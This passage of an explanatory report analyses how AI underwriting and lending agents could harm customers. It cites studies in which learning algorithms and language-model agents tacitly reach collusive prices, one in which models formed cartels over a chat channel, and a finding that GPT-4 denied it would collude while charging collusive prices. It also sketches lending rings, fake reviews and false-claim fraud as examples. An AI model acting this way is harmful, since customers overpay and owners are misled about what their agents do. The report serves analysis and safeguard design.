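Fast agents also can't react to hidden losses. According to the lawsuit, Stream's money was probably lost on 10 October, but customers didn't learn of this until 4 November. The loop between Stream and Elixir was visible on the blockchain, however, and Schlag described it a week before the collapse. An agent that had read the same records could have withdrawn early and been paid in full, at the expense of those who stayed.

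## Collusion on premiums and loan terms

Underwriters can also harm their customers while staying solvent, by keeping premiums high. Suppose ten underwriters each charge $40 a month for $1,000 of cover, on which the expected monthly loss is $20. Any one of them could win every customer by charging $39, so the $40 premium will last only if something stops them from undercutting each other. Economists study this as a repeated game, in which the same sellers set prices many times and can respond to each other's previous prices. The same reasoning applies to lenders, with interest rates in place of premiums.

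### Why nobody undercuts

Suppose 100 traders each buy one policy a month from the cheapest underwriter. If all ten underwriters charge $40, each sells 10 policies and makes an average profit of $200 a month. If one of them charges $39, it sells all 100 and makes an average profit of $1,900 that month. The other nine then permanently cut their premium to $20, the price at which underwriters only break even on average.

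Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit next month. Keeping to $40 is worth

200 + 200δ + 200δ² + … = 200 / (1 − δ)

An underwriter that undercuts by a fraction of a cent makes almost $2,000, once. The two are equal when δ is 0.9. In general, n equal underwriters can hold the high premium if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

which is 0.5 for two underwriters and 0.9 for ten. This is a theorem about what can last. Competing at $20 is also stable, and the formula does not explain how underwriters that never communicate would arrive at $40 in the first place.

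Frequent repricing raises the discount factor, because a price cutter profits only until its rivals respond. The table assumes that owners want a return of 10 percent a year and that customers can switch whenever prices change. In the last column, each underwriter also has a 10 percent chance every month of being closed, replaced or restarted under a new name by its owner.

| How often prices change | Most underwriters that can hold the price | The same, if 10 percent disappear each month |
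|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 11 | None |
| Once a month | 126 | 9 |
| Once a day | 3,830 | 268 |

The figures show how much speed reduces the obstacle to collusion, although nobody expects 3,830 sellers to coordinate without talking. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the research, also lists fast punishment among the ways pricing algorithms can stabilise collusion. Long contracts make fast punishment less effective. If all 100 traders buy annual policies on the same morning, an underwriter that cuts its price that morning keeps them for a year, however fast its rivals react.

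An underwriter that expects to disappear has little future profit to lose, so it has more reason to undercut the others. Returning under a new name does not protect it from a price war, though, because low premiums hurt every seller. Easy entry also makes collusion harder. If anyone with some capital can launch an underwriting agent in an afternoon, a $40 premium will attract newcomers, and the original ten must either share the market with them or cut premiums.

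### What changes when the product is cover

An underwriter needs capital behind every policy, so one that cuts its premium may be unable to take the whole market. If each of the ten has enough capital for only 20 policies, the price cutter doubles its business instead of multiplying it by ten, and the required discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If each has enough for 12, it falls to about 0.17. Limited capital therefore makes a high premium easier to sustain when there are many underwriters. With only two, the required factor stays at 0.5, because the price cutter gains less but its rival also has too little capital to retaliate by taking all its customers.

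The premium may also stay at $40 without collusion if capital is so scarce that no underwriter could cover the extra customers a lower price would attract.

Simulations of other industries fit this pattern. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), algorithms sold a limited stock, much as airlines sell seats, and consistently learned to collude after a brief period of competition. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found signs of tacit collusion mainly where the grid had reached its limits, but describes its results as an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence.

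A cheap policy may also attract the worst risks. Suppose half of the hundred traders have a 1 percent chance of failing and half have a 5 percent chance, so that a policy costs the underwriter $30 on average. Every underwriter charges $45 and has learned which of its own customers are safe. One of them now offers $40 to everyone. Its rivals quietly match the offer for their safe customers and let the risky ones go. Each risky trader costs $50 on average, so the price cutter loses $10 on each one it wins. Fear of this loss helps keep premiums high. But if high premiums have driven safe traders out of the market, a price cut can bring them back, which makes undercutting more profitable.

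Underwriters can hide a discount more easily than most sellers. One that accepts a smaller deductible or less collateral has cut its price without changing the premium. Secret discounts make collusion harder to maintain, because the other underwriters cannot punish discounts they do not notice. A public ledger of policies would reveal the discounts to rivals as well as customers, which could make collusion easier.

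### Refusing cover as a punishment

Underwriters that cover one another can punish a price cutter by refusing to renew its cover. A price war costs each of the nine punishers $200 a month, so they may prefer to let a small cut pass, whereas refusing cover costs them only their profit on one customer. Refusal can also stop the price cutter from gaining customers. To grow from 10 policies to 100, it needs reinsurance for the additional 90, which it would have to buy from the agents losing those customers.

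In the example, ten underwriters with a discount factor of 0.85 could not hold the $40 premium by threatening a price war, because keeping to it is worth $1,333 to each of them and cheating is worth almost $2,000. Cheating no longer pays if the price cutter also loses its own cover the following month and having to back the guarantees it has already sold with its own money costs it $785 or more.

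Human insurers have been accused of colluding on premiums. In the early 1940s, US prosecutors charged the South-Eastern Underwriters Association with fixing fire insurance premiums in six states. The indictment also alleged that the association's nearly 200 member companies cut nonmembers off from reinsurance. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled on whether federal antitrust law applied to insurance, but it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

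The threat to withhold cover from an underwriter that cuts prices is weaker if the price cutter can buy cover from an outside reinsurer. It is also weaker if the price cutter insures the other underwriters, because they lose that protection if they cause it to fail. An agent that can abandon its debts loses no more than its stake and its reputation.

When agents refuse to cover an underwriter that charges too little, it can be hard to tell whether they are punishing it or avoiding a bad risk, because low premiums do make an underwriter a worse risk. The refusal looks more like punishment if they offer cover again as soon as the underwriter raises its premiums, even though its reserves have not changed. AI agents might learn to punish one another this way, but nobody appears to have tested this.

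### Algorithms that learned to charge more

There seems to be no published experiment on whether AI agents collude over insurance premiums or loan rates. The closest studies cover other aspects of insurance pricing. *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via reinforcement learning* (2023) trains a pricing algorithm for a single insurer. *A Two-layer Stochastic Game Approach to Reinsurance Contracting and Competition* (2024) derives the prices two competing reinsurers would charge, and finds that the loading falls to zero when competition is strongest. The evidence on collusion comes from simulated sellers of ordinary goods and simulated traders.

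The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Algorithms using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, repeatedly set prices in a simulated market without communicating. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, even when sellers had different costs or faced different demand. After one seller cut its price, the algorithms charged less for a limited time and then gradually returned to the high price.

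*Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* reports that the algorithms needed 850,000 rounds of practice on average, which would take more than three years at 30 price changes an hour. Newer methods are faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) studied a more advanced learning algorithm in the same kind of two-seller market and found that it could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about ten weeks at that pace. In 36 percent of the simulations, the learned punishments were strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the others, a cut would have been profitable, but typically by only hundredths of a percent.

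Collusion can arise even when sellers cannot see one another's actions. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated trading algorithms that had private information about an asset. Such traders earn more as a group if each trades cautiously, because heavy trading reveals what they know. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously without any agreement. In one of the two mechanisms the paper identifies, they treat an unusual price movement as a sign that somebody has traded too heavily, and respond by trading heavily themselves.

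*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains the other mechanism, which resembles the hot stove effect. After a few unlucky losses, the algorithm stops trying heavy trades, although they are profitable on average.

An underwriting algorithm that reacts too strongly to losses might give up on a lower, more profitable premium even if no rival responded to it. For example, an underwriter with 10 policies at $40 makes an average of $200 a month and loses money in 18 percent of months. If it cuts the premium to $35 and doubles its customers, it makes an average of $300 a month but loses money in 33 percent of months.

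There is less evidence from real markets. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes research on German petrol stations, where pricing software raised margins only in areas with more than one station. A later account adds that in areas with two rival stations, margins rose only after both had adopted the software. This is what one would expect from collusion, but the researchers could not see what the algorithms had learned. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) says that economists still dispute how large the problem is outside the laboratory.

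### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices in a market without years of practice there. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano and colleagues' and ran it 42 times, for 300 rounds each time. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own notes, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist controlling both firms would have charged 1.92.

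Both versions of the instructions led to prices above the competitive level. Agents that were told repeatedly to put profit first earned close to a monopolist's profits. Those told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales charged an average price of 1.69.

Fish and colleagues found some evidence of reward and punishment, but the punishments look too mild to explain the prices. In the higher-priced runs, a 10-cent price cut by one agent lowered the other's price by about 1 cent in the next round, and would eventually lower it by about 2 cents if the first agent kept its price there. An agent that made this cut from the monopoly price would then earn about 10 percent more than before. The estimated response averages over ordinary price movements, and a large cut might provoke a harsher one. But when an agent with the first set of instructions faced one with the second, the one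 that charged less earned more.

Agents' expectations may matter more than what their rivals do. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup.

Under the repeated-game condition, impatience should lower prices. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, but prices hardly moved, averaging 1.685 instead of 1.689. They did not tell the agents how much better, so the agents may still have been patient enough to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that unequal patience undermines high prices between language models, because the less patient agent has more reason to undercut. Underwriters with different owners might well differ in patience.

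High prices also persisted with better models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and the agents captured about 43 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would have made.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), an experiment from Pusan National University, tested markets with four sellers and combined models from different companies. It used the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each kind of market ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

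| Market | Share of a monopolist's extra profit |
|---|---|
| Four Claude agents | 79% |
| Four Gemini agents | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek agents | 24% |
| Four GPT agents | −15% |
| Two Claude and two Gemini agents | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

In most runs, the GPT agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that the agents lost customers, so their negative score does not mean that they competed. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini agent opened, although a monopolist would have charged 2.05. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each earned less than half of what it would have made by competing.

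Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Of the seven mixed markets Lee tested, only the one containing one of each model did significantly worse than its single-model counterparts, and one such result in seven could be due to chance. Lee reports that *Institutional AI* (2026), which had pairs of models choose quantities instead of prices, found about as much collusion between different companies' models as between copies of one. Variety among underwriters would reduce the risk of a shared fault, but it may not lower premiums.

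In mixed markets, Gemini agents opened and settled at the highest prices, while Claude and DeepSeek agents charged slightly less and took more of the profit. An investigator who looked only for the underwriter that raised its premium first could therefore miss those that profited most.

Once prices had settled, the agents rarely punished undercutting. After round 30, the Claude agents lowered their own price in response to 18 percent of new undercuts, and the Gemini agents in response to 22 percent. Lee counted any undercut of a cent or more, and a seller has little reason to start a price war over a cent. Sellers still had an incentive to make larger cuts, since one that dropped to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit by about 70 percent.

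### High prices without a threat

Critics argue that much of what researchers call algorithmic collusion involves no reward or punishment. Those cases would not count under the definition that uses reward and punishment to distinguish collusion from ordinary high prices, although customers pay just as much.

Poor exploration is one explanation. Suppose two underwriters share the 100 traders and can charge $40 or $32. If both charge $40, each makes $1,000 a month, and if both charge $32, each makes $600. If only one charges $32, it takes every customer and makes $1,200. An algorithm that happens to try $32 only in months when its rival does too will record $600 for the low premium and $1,000 for the high one. It will keep charging $40 because it has no record of the $1,200 it could make by undercutting alone.

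*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes "spontaneous coupling", in which algorithms' estimates become statistically linked as they learn. The algorithms then tend to switch prices together, so they can reach collusive prices without relying on coincidence. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds apparently collusive prices even among algorithms with no direct knowledge that their rivals exist.

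In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) rule out every means of collusion they could identify. The two firms in their model care only about the present, so threats of future punishment cannot influence them. Each firm chooses its pricing rule independently and updates it as data arrive. Prices still occasionally rise to collusive levels.

The algorithm's design strongly affects prices. Hadfield and Koh cite research by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin in which forcing algorithms to explore more pushed prices towards the competitive level. *Learning to Charge More* describes another remedy, which John Asker and colleagues tested. An algorithm that also estimates what it would have earned at prices it did not charge learns about the $1,200 and competes, while algorithms that learned only from their own actions stayed close to the monopoly price.

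Algorithms that learn to collude in training may not collude with rivals they did not train with. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), collusion between Q-learning algorithms vanished when they met new rivals, and it did not return with further training. A critique by Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel also questions whether Q-learning would learn to collude in practice. *Management Science* published it in June 2026, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026). These objections apply less to language models, which do not need to train together in a market. They were trained on much of the same writing about business, so their outputs may reflect similar ideas about price wars from the start.

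Economists generally expect collusion to get harder as the number of sellers grows, and experiments with people support this. Algorithms have still kept prices up with four sellers in Lee's study and with three and five in *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024). But the sale format can matter as much as the number of sellers. *Algorithmic collusion and the minimum price Markov game* simulated tenders in which the lowest bid wins and found that they generally resisted tacit coordination. A trader that asked several underwriters for sealed quotes and took the cheapest would be running a similar tender.

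### Forcing a price cut

Researchers can distinguish punishment from poor learning by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching how the others respond. For example, an experimenter could make one of the two underwriters charge $32 for a month and then let it choose freely again.

| What happens next | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The rival stays at $40 | No punishment; habit or poor exploration keeps the premium high |
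| The rival charges less for a few months, then both return to $40 | Reward and punishment |
| Both premiums fall and stay low | The high premium was not stable |

The underwriter earns an extra $200 in the month of the forced cut. If the rival responds by charging $20 for two months, the underwriter loses $2,000 of profit, so an agent that can foresee this will not cut its price voluntarily.

The test can mislead. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* shows that an algorithm can learn to follow any price cut of its own with further low prices, whatever its rival does. An observer would see premiums fall and recover and might wrongly attribute this to the rival. The paper suggests retraining one algorithm while keeping the other fixed. If the two were colluding, the retrained one learns to exploit its rival's high price. A version of this retraining test can use data from a single algorithm,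 which would help a regulator that cannot experiment on a live market.

A test for collusion among underwriters that reinsure one another would need to track cover as well as premiums. The rivals could punish an underwriter for cutting its price by no longer reinsuring it, while still charging $40 themselves, and price data alone would not show this.

### Rating bureaus

Human insurers have long shared their loss records through organisations called rating bureaus, because more data gives better estimates of risk. If traders fail at a rate of 2 percent a month, an underwriter with 100 of them sees about 24 failures a year, and chance typically moves that number by about 20 percent. Ten such underwriters that pool their records see about 240 failures, and chance typically moves the total by only about 6 percent. Better estimates help small insurers compete with large ones and make insurers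 less likely to charge too little to pay claims.

Many American bureaus went further and published premiums that included an allowance for expenses and profit. Members no longer had to guess what the others would charge, and everyone could see who departed from the bureau's rate. The repeated-game formula doesn't explain how sellers find a common high price, and publishing premiums solved that problem.

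The 1944 ruling made insurers subject to federal antitrust law, but the following year Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act. The act exempted much of the insurance business where states regulate it, though not boycotts, coercion or intimidation. In 1989 the Insurance Services Office, the largest US bureau for property and liability insurance, announced that it would stop publishing recommended premiums. It would instead provide estimates of expected losses, to which each insurer would add its own expenses and profit.

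Agents that underwrite one another could share a registry of failures or use a service that recommends a premium to each underwriter. Either would improve their estimates, but the service would also give them a price to coordinate on. Both would spread any error in the data to every underwriter that used them. The registry could have much the same effect as recommended premiums if all the underwriters ran the same model and it added the same 25 percent loading to the shared loss figures.

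### What competition law prohibits

Competition law mostly concerns how sellers arrive at a price. In the United States, the rule against collusion requires an agreement, so sellers that merely watch one another and charge the same high price do not break it. *The Illusion of Collusion* explains that when prices move together, courts sometimes look for "plus factors", circumstantial evidence that the sellers coordinated. European law also forbids "concerted practices" that fall short of an agreement, but it lets firms adapt to what they see their rivals doing. Ten underwriting agents that each learned independently to keep premiums at $40 would probably break neither set of rules, even if their customers paid as much as a cartel would charge.

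According to *Learning to Charge More*, the algorithmic pricing cases in US courts so far have fitted the traditional idea of an agreement. Several concern shared software. The Cato Institute (2026) describes lawsuits over RealPage, which landlords use to set rents, and Rainmaker, which hotels use to set room rates. Plaintiffs in both allege that competitors coordinated through the software instead of directly. Las Vegas hotels defeated the Rainmaker suit on appeal in August 2025. An underwriting service that collected confidential data from rival underwriters and recommended premiums to each of them would risk similar claims.

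Agents that can talk to one another may leave clearer evidence. The LessWrong post *Emergent price-fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which language models used an optional chat channel to form cartels. One model suggested that all the sellers ask for 63 in the next round, with "no undercutting". None of the models' instructions mentioned collusion.

The agents' owners might not know about the collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, its answer was no. A business could believe that answer and still end up charging collusive prices.

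Underwriters face more legal risk if they refuse cover together. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), several US states accused insurers and reinsurers of withholding reinsurance to force changes in the terms of liability policies. The Supreme Court held that some of the alleged conduct could count as a boycott, which the McCarran-Ferguson antitrust exemption does not protect. The states' argument would be much harder to make against underwriters that each decided independently to stop covering a price cutter.

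United States law treats a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as a single business, so agreements among them do not count as illegal conspiracy. If one owner ran all ten underwriters under different names, they could agree on $40 without breaking the rule against collusion, and customers comparing their quotes would see what looked like ten separate sellers.

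## False vouching, lax standards and reliance on rescue

An owner who runs ten underwriters under different names could also have them vouch for one another. Outsiders would see ten agents with good records, although nobody independent had ever dealt with them. This hides risk from whoever bears it. Underwriters can also build up the same risk without coordinating, if each expects a rescue or finds it profitable to fail when the others do.

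### Loans that exist to make a record

Suppose each of the ten agents borrows $100 from the next one every morning, with a third agent as guarantor, and repays it every evening. After 30 days the ring has 300 repaid loans and no defaults. A lender who mistook those loans for real, independent business could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the default rate was below 1 percent. Each agent then borrows $1,000 from that lender and disappears, so any guarantees from other members of the ring are worthless.

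The owner gains up to $10,000 at the lender's expense. Honest newcomers also lose, because a lender cheated this way will probably demand more collateral from anyone with a short history.

Favourable reviews are even cheaper to fake. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues of the ERC-8004 agent registries on three blockchains. More than 98 percent of feedback records had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. The median fee for submitting a record was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain, so 300 records would cost $16.50 on Ethereum or $1.26 on BNB Chain. Reviews without such evidence may be genuine, but an underwriter has little way to tell them from invented ones.

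*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no registry of independent checks in use on the main networks it studied. It also notes that an agent's identity is a token its holder can transfer, so somebody could build a record and sell it. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) counts 980 feedback records from 197 addresses. There may be fewer reviewers than addresses. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, warns that an adversary can use multiple identities to manipulate reputations or trade with itself.

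In a lending ring, the same money keeps returning to where it started. The members have few outside counterparties, and their wallets may have received their first funds from the same address. But honest suppliers that mostly trade with one another can look similar, and a careful ring owner will mix in some real business to disguise the pattern.

The trust of outsiders who have their own money at risk is harder to fake. *AgentValve* uses this to limit what a ring can gain. If honest agents are willing to extend a total of $200 of credit to a group, adding a thousand new identities to the group doesn't raise that total. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tying every agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner. That would expose a ring with a single owner, but not one run by several owners who are colluding.

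### Sharing the proceeds of a false claim

An insurer that pays a false claim and gets half of the money back still loses the other half, so it profits from the fraud only if the money comes from someone else. In the example with the trader, the guarantor passes 80 percent of its claims to an insurer. Suppose the owner and the guarantor report a $1,000 loss that never happened. The guarantor pays the owner $1,000 and recovers $800 from the insurer, and the owner secretly returns the $1,000. After the $19 reinsurance premium, the two have $781 to share. The insurer loses that amount and may later raise premiums for its honest customers to recover it.

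The number of claims may not reveal the fraud. A guarantor with 100 such policies has about 24 real claims a year. One false claim a month raises this to 36 and brings in $9,600 from the insurer. An honest guarantor would have 36 or more claims in about 1 percent of years by chance, so an insurer covering a hundred of them should expect roughly one such case a year. Better evidence would be payments from claimants back to the guarantor, or a guarantor that contests the claims it has to pay itself but never the ones it can pass on.

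A shared reserve allows a different fraud, against other claimants. Hua and colleagues' system pays claims in the order users file them. A provider that knew many valid claims were coming could deliberately break its promise to ten accomplices, who would file first. If the reserve covers ten payouts, the accomplices would empty it and return the money to the provider, and the real victims would have to wait until the provider added more. The fraud would leave a burst of claims from new users just before the valid claims. This is a conjecture based on the published rules.

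### Passing each other's clients

In a layered design, users might accept an agent only after two underwriters have approved it. Suppose each underwriter has 100 applicants a month and sends them to the other for a second opinion. Ten of each hundred are bad risks, each with a 20 percent chance of losing $1,000 that month, and a $1 check would reveal them.

If each underwriter approves the other's applicants without checking, each keeps ten more clients, worth $6 apiece after reinsurance, and saves $100 on checks. Each gains $160, but its clients' expected losses rise by $2,000. An underwriter that bears 20 percent of its clients' losses, as the guarantor does, would pay $400 of this and is better off if both check. An underwriter that passes on 95 percent of losses would pay only $100 and come out $60 ahead.

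When two underwriters approve each other's bad clients, they and those clients gain, while reinsurers lose, and so do users once the reserves run out. The underwriters can arrive at this without discussing it. If each rejects more of the other's clients after a month in which the other rejected its own, both may learn that leniency is more profitable, much as sellers can learn not to undercut each other.

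If two AI underwriters relaxed their standards for each other's clients, each would approve a far larger share of its partner's clients than of anyone else's, and those clients would fail more often. A high approval rate alone could mean that both use the same sound checklist. A reinsurer could test for lax checks by submitting an application that any real check would reject. Reciprocal laxity, like the false-claims ring, is inferred from incentives and has not been observed among AI underwriters.

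### Harmful agents in a simulated market

A ring can rob one lender without disturbing the wider market. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined how many harmful agents it takes to cause a general failure. It simulated markets of 100 to 2,000 agents that traded three assets and exchanged messages over a social network for 30 days. In the main scenario, harmful agents bought an asset, promoted it and then sold it to those who believed them. A market counted as collapsed if the harmful messages spread widely and either the asset's price became badly distorted or the asset became very hard to trade.

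Zhang and colleagues ran each setting 12 times and estimated the share of harmful agents at which half the runs collapsed. This threshold fell from 4.7 percent in markets of 100 agents to 2.2 percent in markets of 2,000. The number of harmful agents at the threshold still rose, from about 5 to 44, and the same number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger market.

The estimate for the largest market is uncertain because the simulation reached the halfway point only at the highest share tested there, 2.2 percent. In a later comparison with six runs per setting, the 2,000-agent market did not reach that point.

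The results are mainly about how misleading messages spread. Doubling the average number of links between agents lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points. When harmful messages could travel only one step, collapse never reached 50 percent in the tested range. Showing agents prices from an undisturbed market made almost no difference.

The simulation provides little evidence about underwriting, because no agent lent to, guaranteed or insured another, so no default could spread. At most 10 of the 2,000 agents used a language model, and markets in which every agent followed fixed rules showed the same general pattern. In the scenario closest to a lending ring, accounts traded with one another to fake activity and then withdrew. Even with 12 percent of agents taking part, this reached only about 8 percent of the severity that counted as collapse. That figure excludes the money that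 lenders could lose by trusting a fake record.

### Rescue for those who fail together

Underwriters can end up with the same risk without deceiving anyone. For example, two underwriters are choosing where to keep their reserves, and every option fails 10 percent of the time. A rescuer steps in only if both fail, and the rescue is worth 50 to each. If they choose unrelated risks, both fail 1 percent of the time, so the expected value of the rescue to each is 0.5. The second underwriter can raise this to 5 just by copying the first's choice, because both then fail together 10 percent of the time.

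Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, study this incentive among banks and include a reason not to copy. A bank that survives alone can buy its failed rival cheaply. With unrelated risks, that opportunity arises 9 percent of the time in the example, so copying brings an expected gain of

0.1 × 0.9 × (value of the rescue − gain from buying the failed rival)

If buying the rival is worth nothing, copying gains 4.5, the difference between 5 and 0.5. If it is worth 30, copying still gains 1.8. If it is worth more than 50, the underwriters do better by choosing different risks.

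In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, the regulator has good reason to rescue both banks when they fail together. A surviving bank could take over a single failed one, but when both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run the banks less well, and a rescue may cost less than that lost value. The regulator can discourage banks from copying each other by taking a share of the banks it rescues. If a rescue is worth 50 to a bank's owners and taking over a failed rival is worth 30, a 40 percent share would reduce the value of the rescue to 30 and remove the reason to copy. But owners left with too little of the profit would run the bank badly, which limits the share the regulator can take.

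If failures are rare enough, the regulator would do better to commit to closing both banks when both fail. The banks would not believe this promise, because rescuing them at that point would be cheaper than closing them.

A small bank has more reason to copy a large one than the reverse. The small bank cannot afford to buy the large bank, and it is rescued only if the large bank fails too. The large bank can buy the small one and may be rescued either way, so it prefers to be different. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite evidence that US regional banks followed 24 large banks into lending to less-developed countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. The regional banks may simply have thought the large ones knew more. Still, the model suggests that a market of many small guarantor agents could be especially prone to copying.

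*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion about rescues that help everyone at once, such as a cut in interest rates: "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Much of the cost of such a rescue is the same however many banks need it, so the authorities act only when many are in trouble. If a platform could pause all forced sales at a cost of $1 million, and each failed underwriter would cost it $100,000, it would do so only to save more than ten underwriters. It therefore makes sense for an underwriter to take a risk if forty-nine others are taking the same one, but not if only four are.

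In the model, a surviving bank has no special advantage in taking over a failed one, so nothing offsets the incentive to copy other banks, and banks make their risks as similar as they can. Breaking large banks into smaller ones does not help, because rescue depends on how much trouble the banks are in as a group.

### Why linked banks hold similar assets

Underwriters may have reason to take on the same risk even if nobody will rescue them. *Systemic risk shifting in financial networks* (Elliott, Georg and Hazell, 2021) uses German supervisory records from 2006 to 2014 to compare banks' loans to firms with their loans to one another. Banks that lent to similar firms also lent more to each other. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of similarity was associated with about 31 percent (€13.8 million) more net lending between two banks.

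Elliott and colleagues attribute the pattern to the owners' limited liability. Suppose each of the two underwriters also has a claim of 20 on the other, which is worthless if the other fails. If their risks are unrelated, each underwriter has a 9 percent chance of surviving while the other fails, which gives an expected loss of 1.8. If they take the same risk, they always fail together, and the worthless claim costs the owners nothing more because they have already lost everything.

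The underwriter's customers bear that cost. When the two partners hold unrelated risks, a failed underwriter can usually still collect from its partner, which adds an expected 1.8 to what its customers can recover, but when they hold the same risk, the claim on the partner adds nothing. The owners gain exactly what the customers lose, before counting any further damage from both partners failing at once.

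The German data fit this explanation but do not prove it, because a bank that lends to steelmakers may also find it easier to judge another bank that does. Elliott and colleagues point to a closer precedent for insurance. In the United States before 2008, investment banks shared their subprime mortgage risk with specialist bond insurers, although those insurers were exposed to subprime mortgages through their other businesses.

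AI agents with little money in their wallets would have similar incentives. A guarantor whose owner can lose only $300 has little reason to avoid an insurer that runs on the same model, because the insurer's failure matters to the owner only if the guarantor survives.

### Who might rescue an agent market

A platform that earns fees from agents' trades might cover losses to keep its customers if the rescue cost less than the business it would otherwise lose. A government would be more likely to step in if the losses reached households, banks or payments outside the agent market, as US authorities feared AIG's losses would.

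A model developer might compensate customers after a faulty update. An owner whose agent alone loses money has trouble showing that the model was to blame, but if a thousand agents lose money in the same hour, the cause is much clearer, and so is the damage to the developer's reputation. Compensation could then work like a rescue that pays only when many agents fail together, which would give owners a reason to choose the most popular model. This too is conjecture, and the developer's contract might rule out any payment.

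A protocol's token holders have rescued investors before. In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million of ether from The DAO, an investment fund that held about a seventh of all ether. Most of the Ethereum community adopted a change to the blockchain that returned the money. The next year, a software accident froze wallets containing about $150 million, only about half a percent of all ether, and a proposal to recover it failed. The two cases differed in other ways, but they are consistent with the idea that a rescue depends on how much of the community is affected.

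A rescue's effect on incentives also depends on who receives the money. The US government took almost 80 percent of AIG when it rescued the company, so shareholders gained little, but the buyers of AIG's swaps were paid. An underwriter's owner would not seek a rescue on those terms, but customers who expected one would have less reason to check whether the underwriter was sound. Elliott and colleagues describe Erol's research on this "network hazard", in which firms that expect bailouts worry less about whom their counterparties deal with.

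### Whether agents would count on a rescue

The argument about rescue holds only if someone responds to the incentive to share risks with others. Human owners could respond by choosing the same model or reserve token as everyone else, even if their agents knew nothing about rescues. Agents that learn by trial and error might not discover the incentive, because two underwriters with unrelated risks fail together only once in a hundred periods.

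Language models are trained on text about bank bailouts, so they could come to expect a rescue without having experienced one. It is less clear whether they would act on that expectation, since the models in Hansen and Lee's experiment mostly passed up chances to profit from herding.

Reliance on rescue could spread even if nobody planned it. In the example, an underwriter with a separate risk fails without rescue in 9 percent of periods, so it has about a 32 percent chance of lasting 12 periods. Underwriters that share the common risk fail just as often, but the rescuer saves them every time. Owners who copied whichever agents had survived would mostly copy those with the common risk.

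Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same simulated market with and without a rescuer for joint failures, using the same models and letting each agent choose where to keep its reserve. If the agents' choices became more alike only in the market with a rescuer, and before any rescue took place, the agents would be anticipating rescue. If the choices became alike only after copies of survivors replaced failed agents, selection would be the better explanation. If the choices were equally alike in both markets, the cause would have to be something else, such as the shared model or limited liability.

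## Safeguards and their side effects

Human finance has tools for dealing with most of these failures, and designers could adapt many of them for AI agents. Each tool has drawbacks and can make a different failure more likely. Evidence about their effects comes almost entirely from human markets, because nobody has tried these safeguards on a working market of agents that underwrite one another.

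| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and collateral rules | Underwriters that cannot pay | Idle money | Forced sales, collusion |
| Exposure limits | Default cascades | More counterparties to check | Underwriters failing together |
| Central clearing | Chains and circles of debt | Margin and a default fund | Dependence on one institution |
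| Mutual reserves | Losses too large for one member | Regular and emergency contributions | Carelessness, price coordination |
| Trading halts | Forced sales and runs | Blocked payments | A rush to sell before the halt |
| Limits on reliance on one model | Correlated failure | Weaker or dearer models | More frequent small failures |
| Public registers | Hidden promises | Loss of privacy | Collusion, runs |
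| Partial separation | Losses that reach outsiders | Less useful agents | Runs at the exit |

### Capital and collateral

Capital rules set how much of its own money an underwriter must hold against the policies it writes, and collateral rules set how much the agents it covers must pledge. Most underwriters could not afford to back every policy in full, so a regulator or protocol would probably require only a fraction, as bank regulators do.

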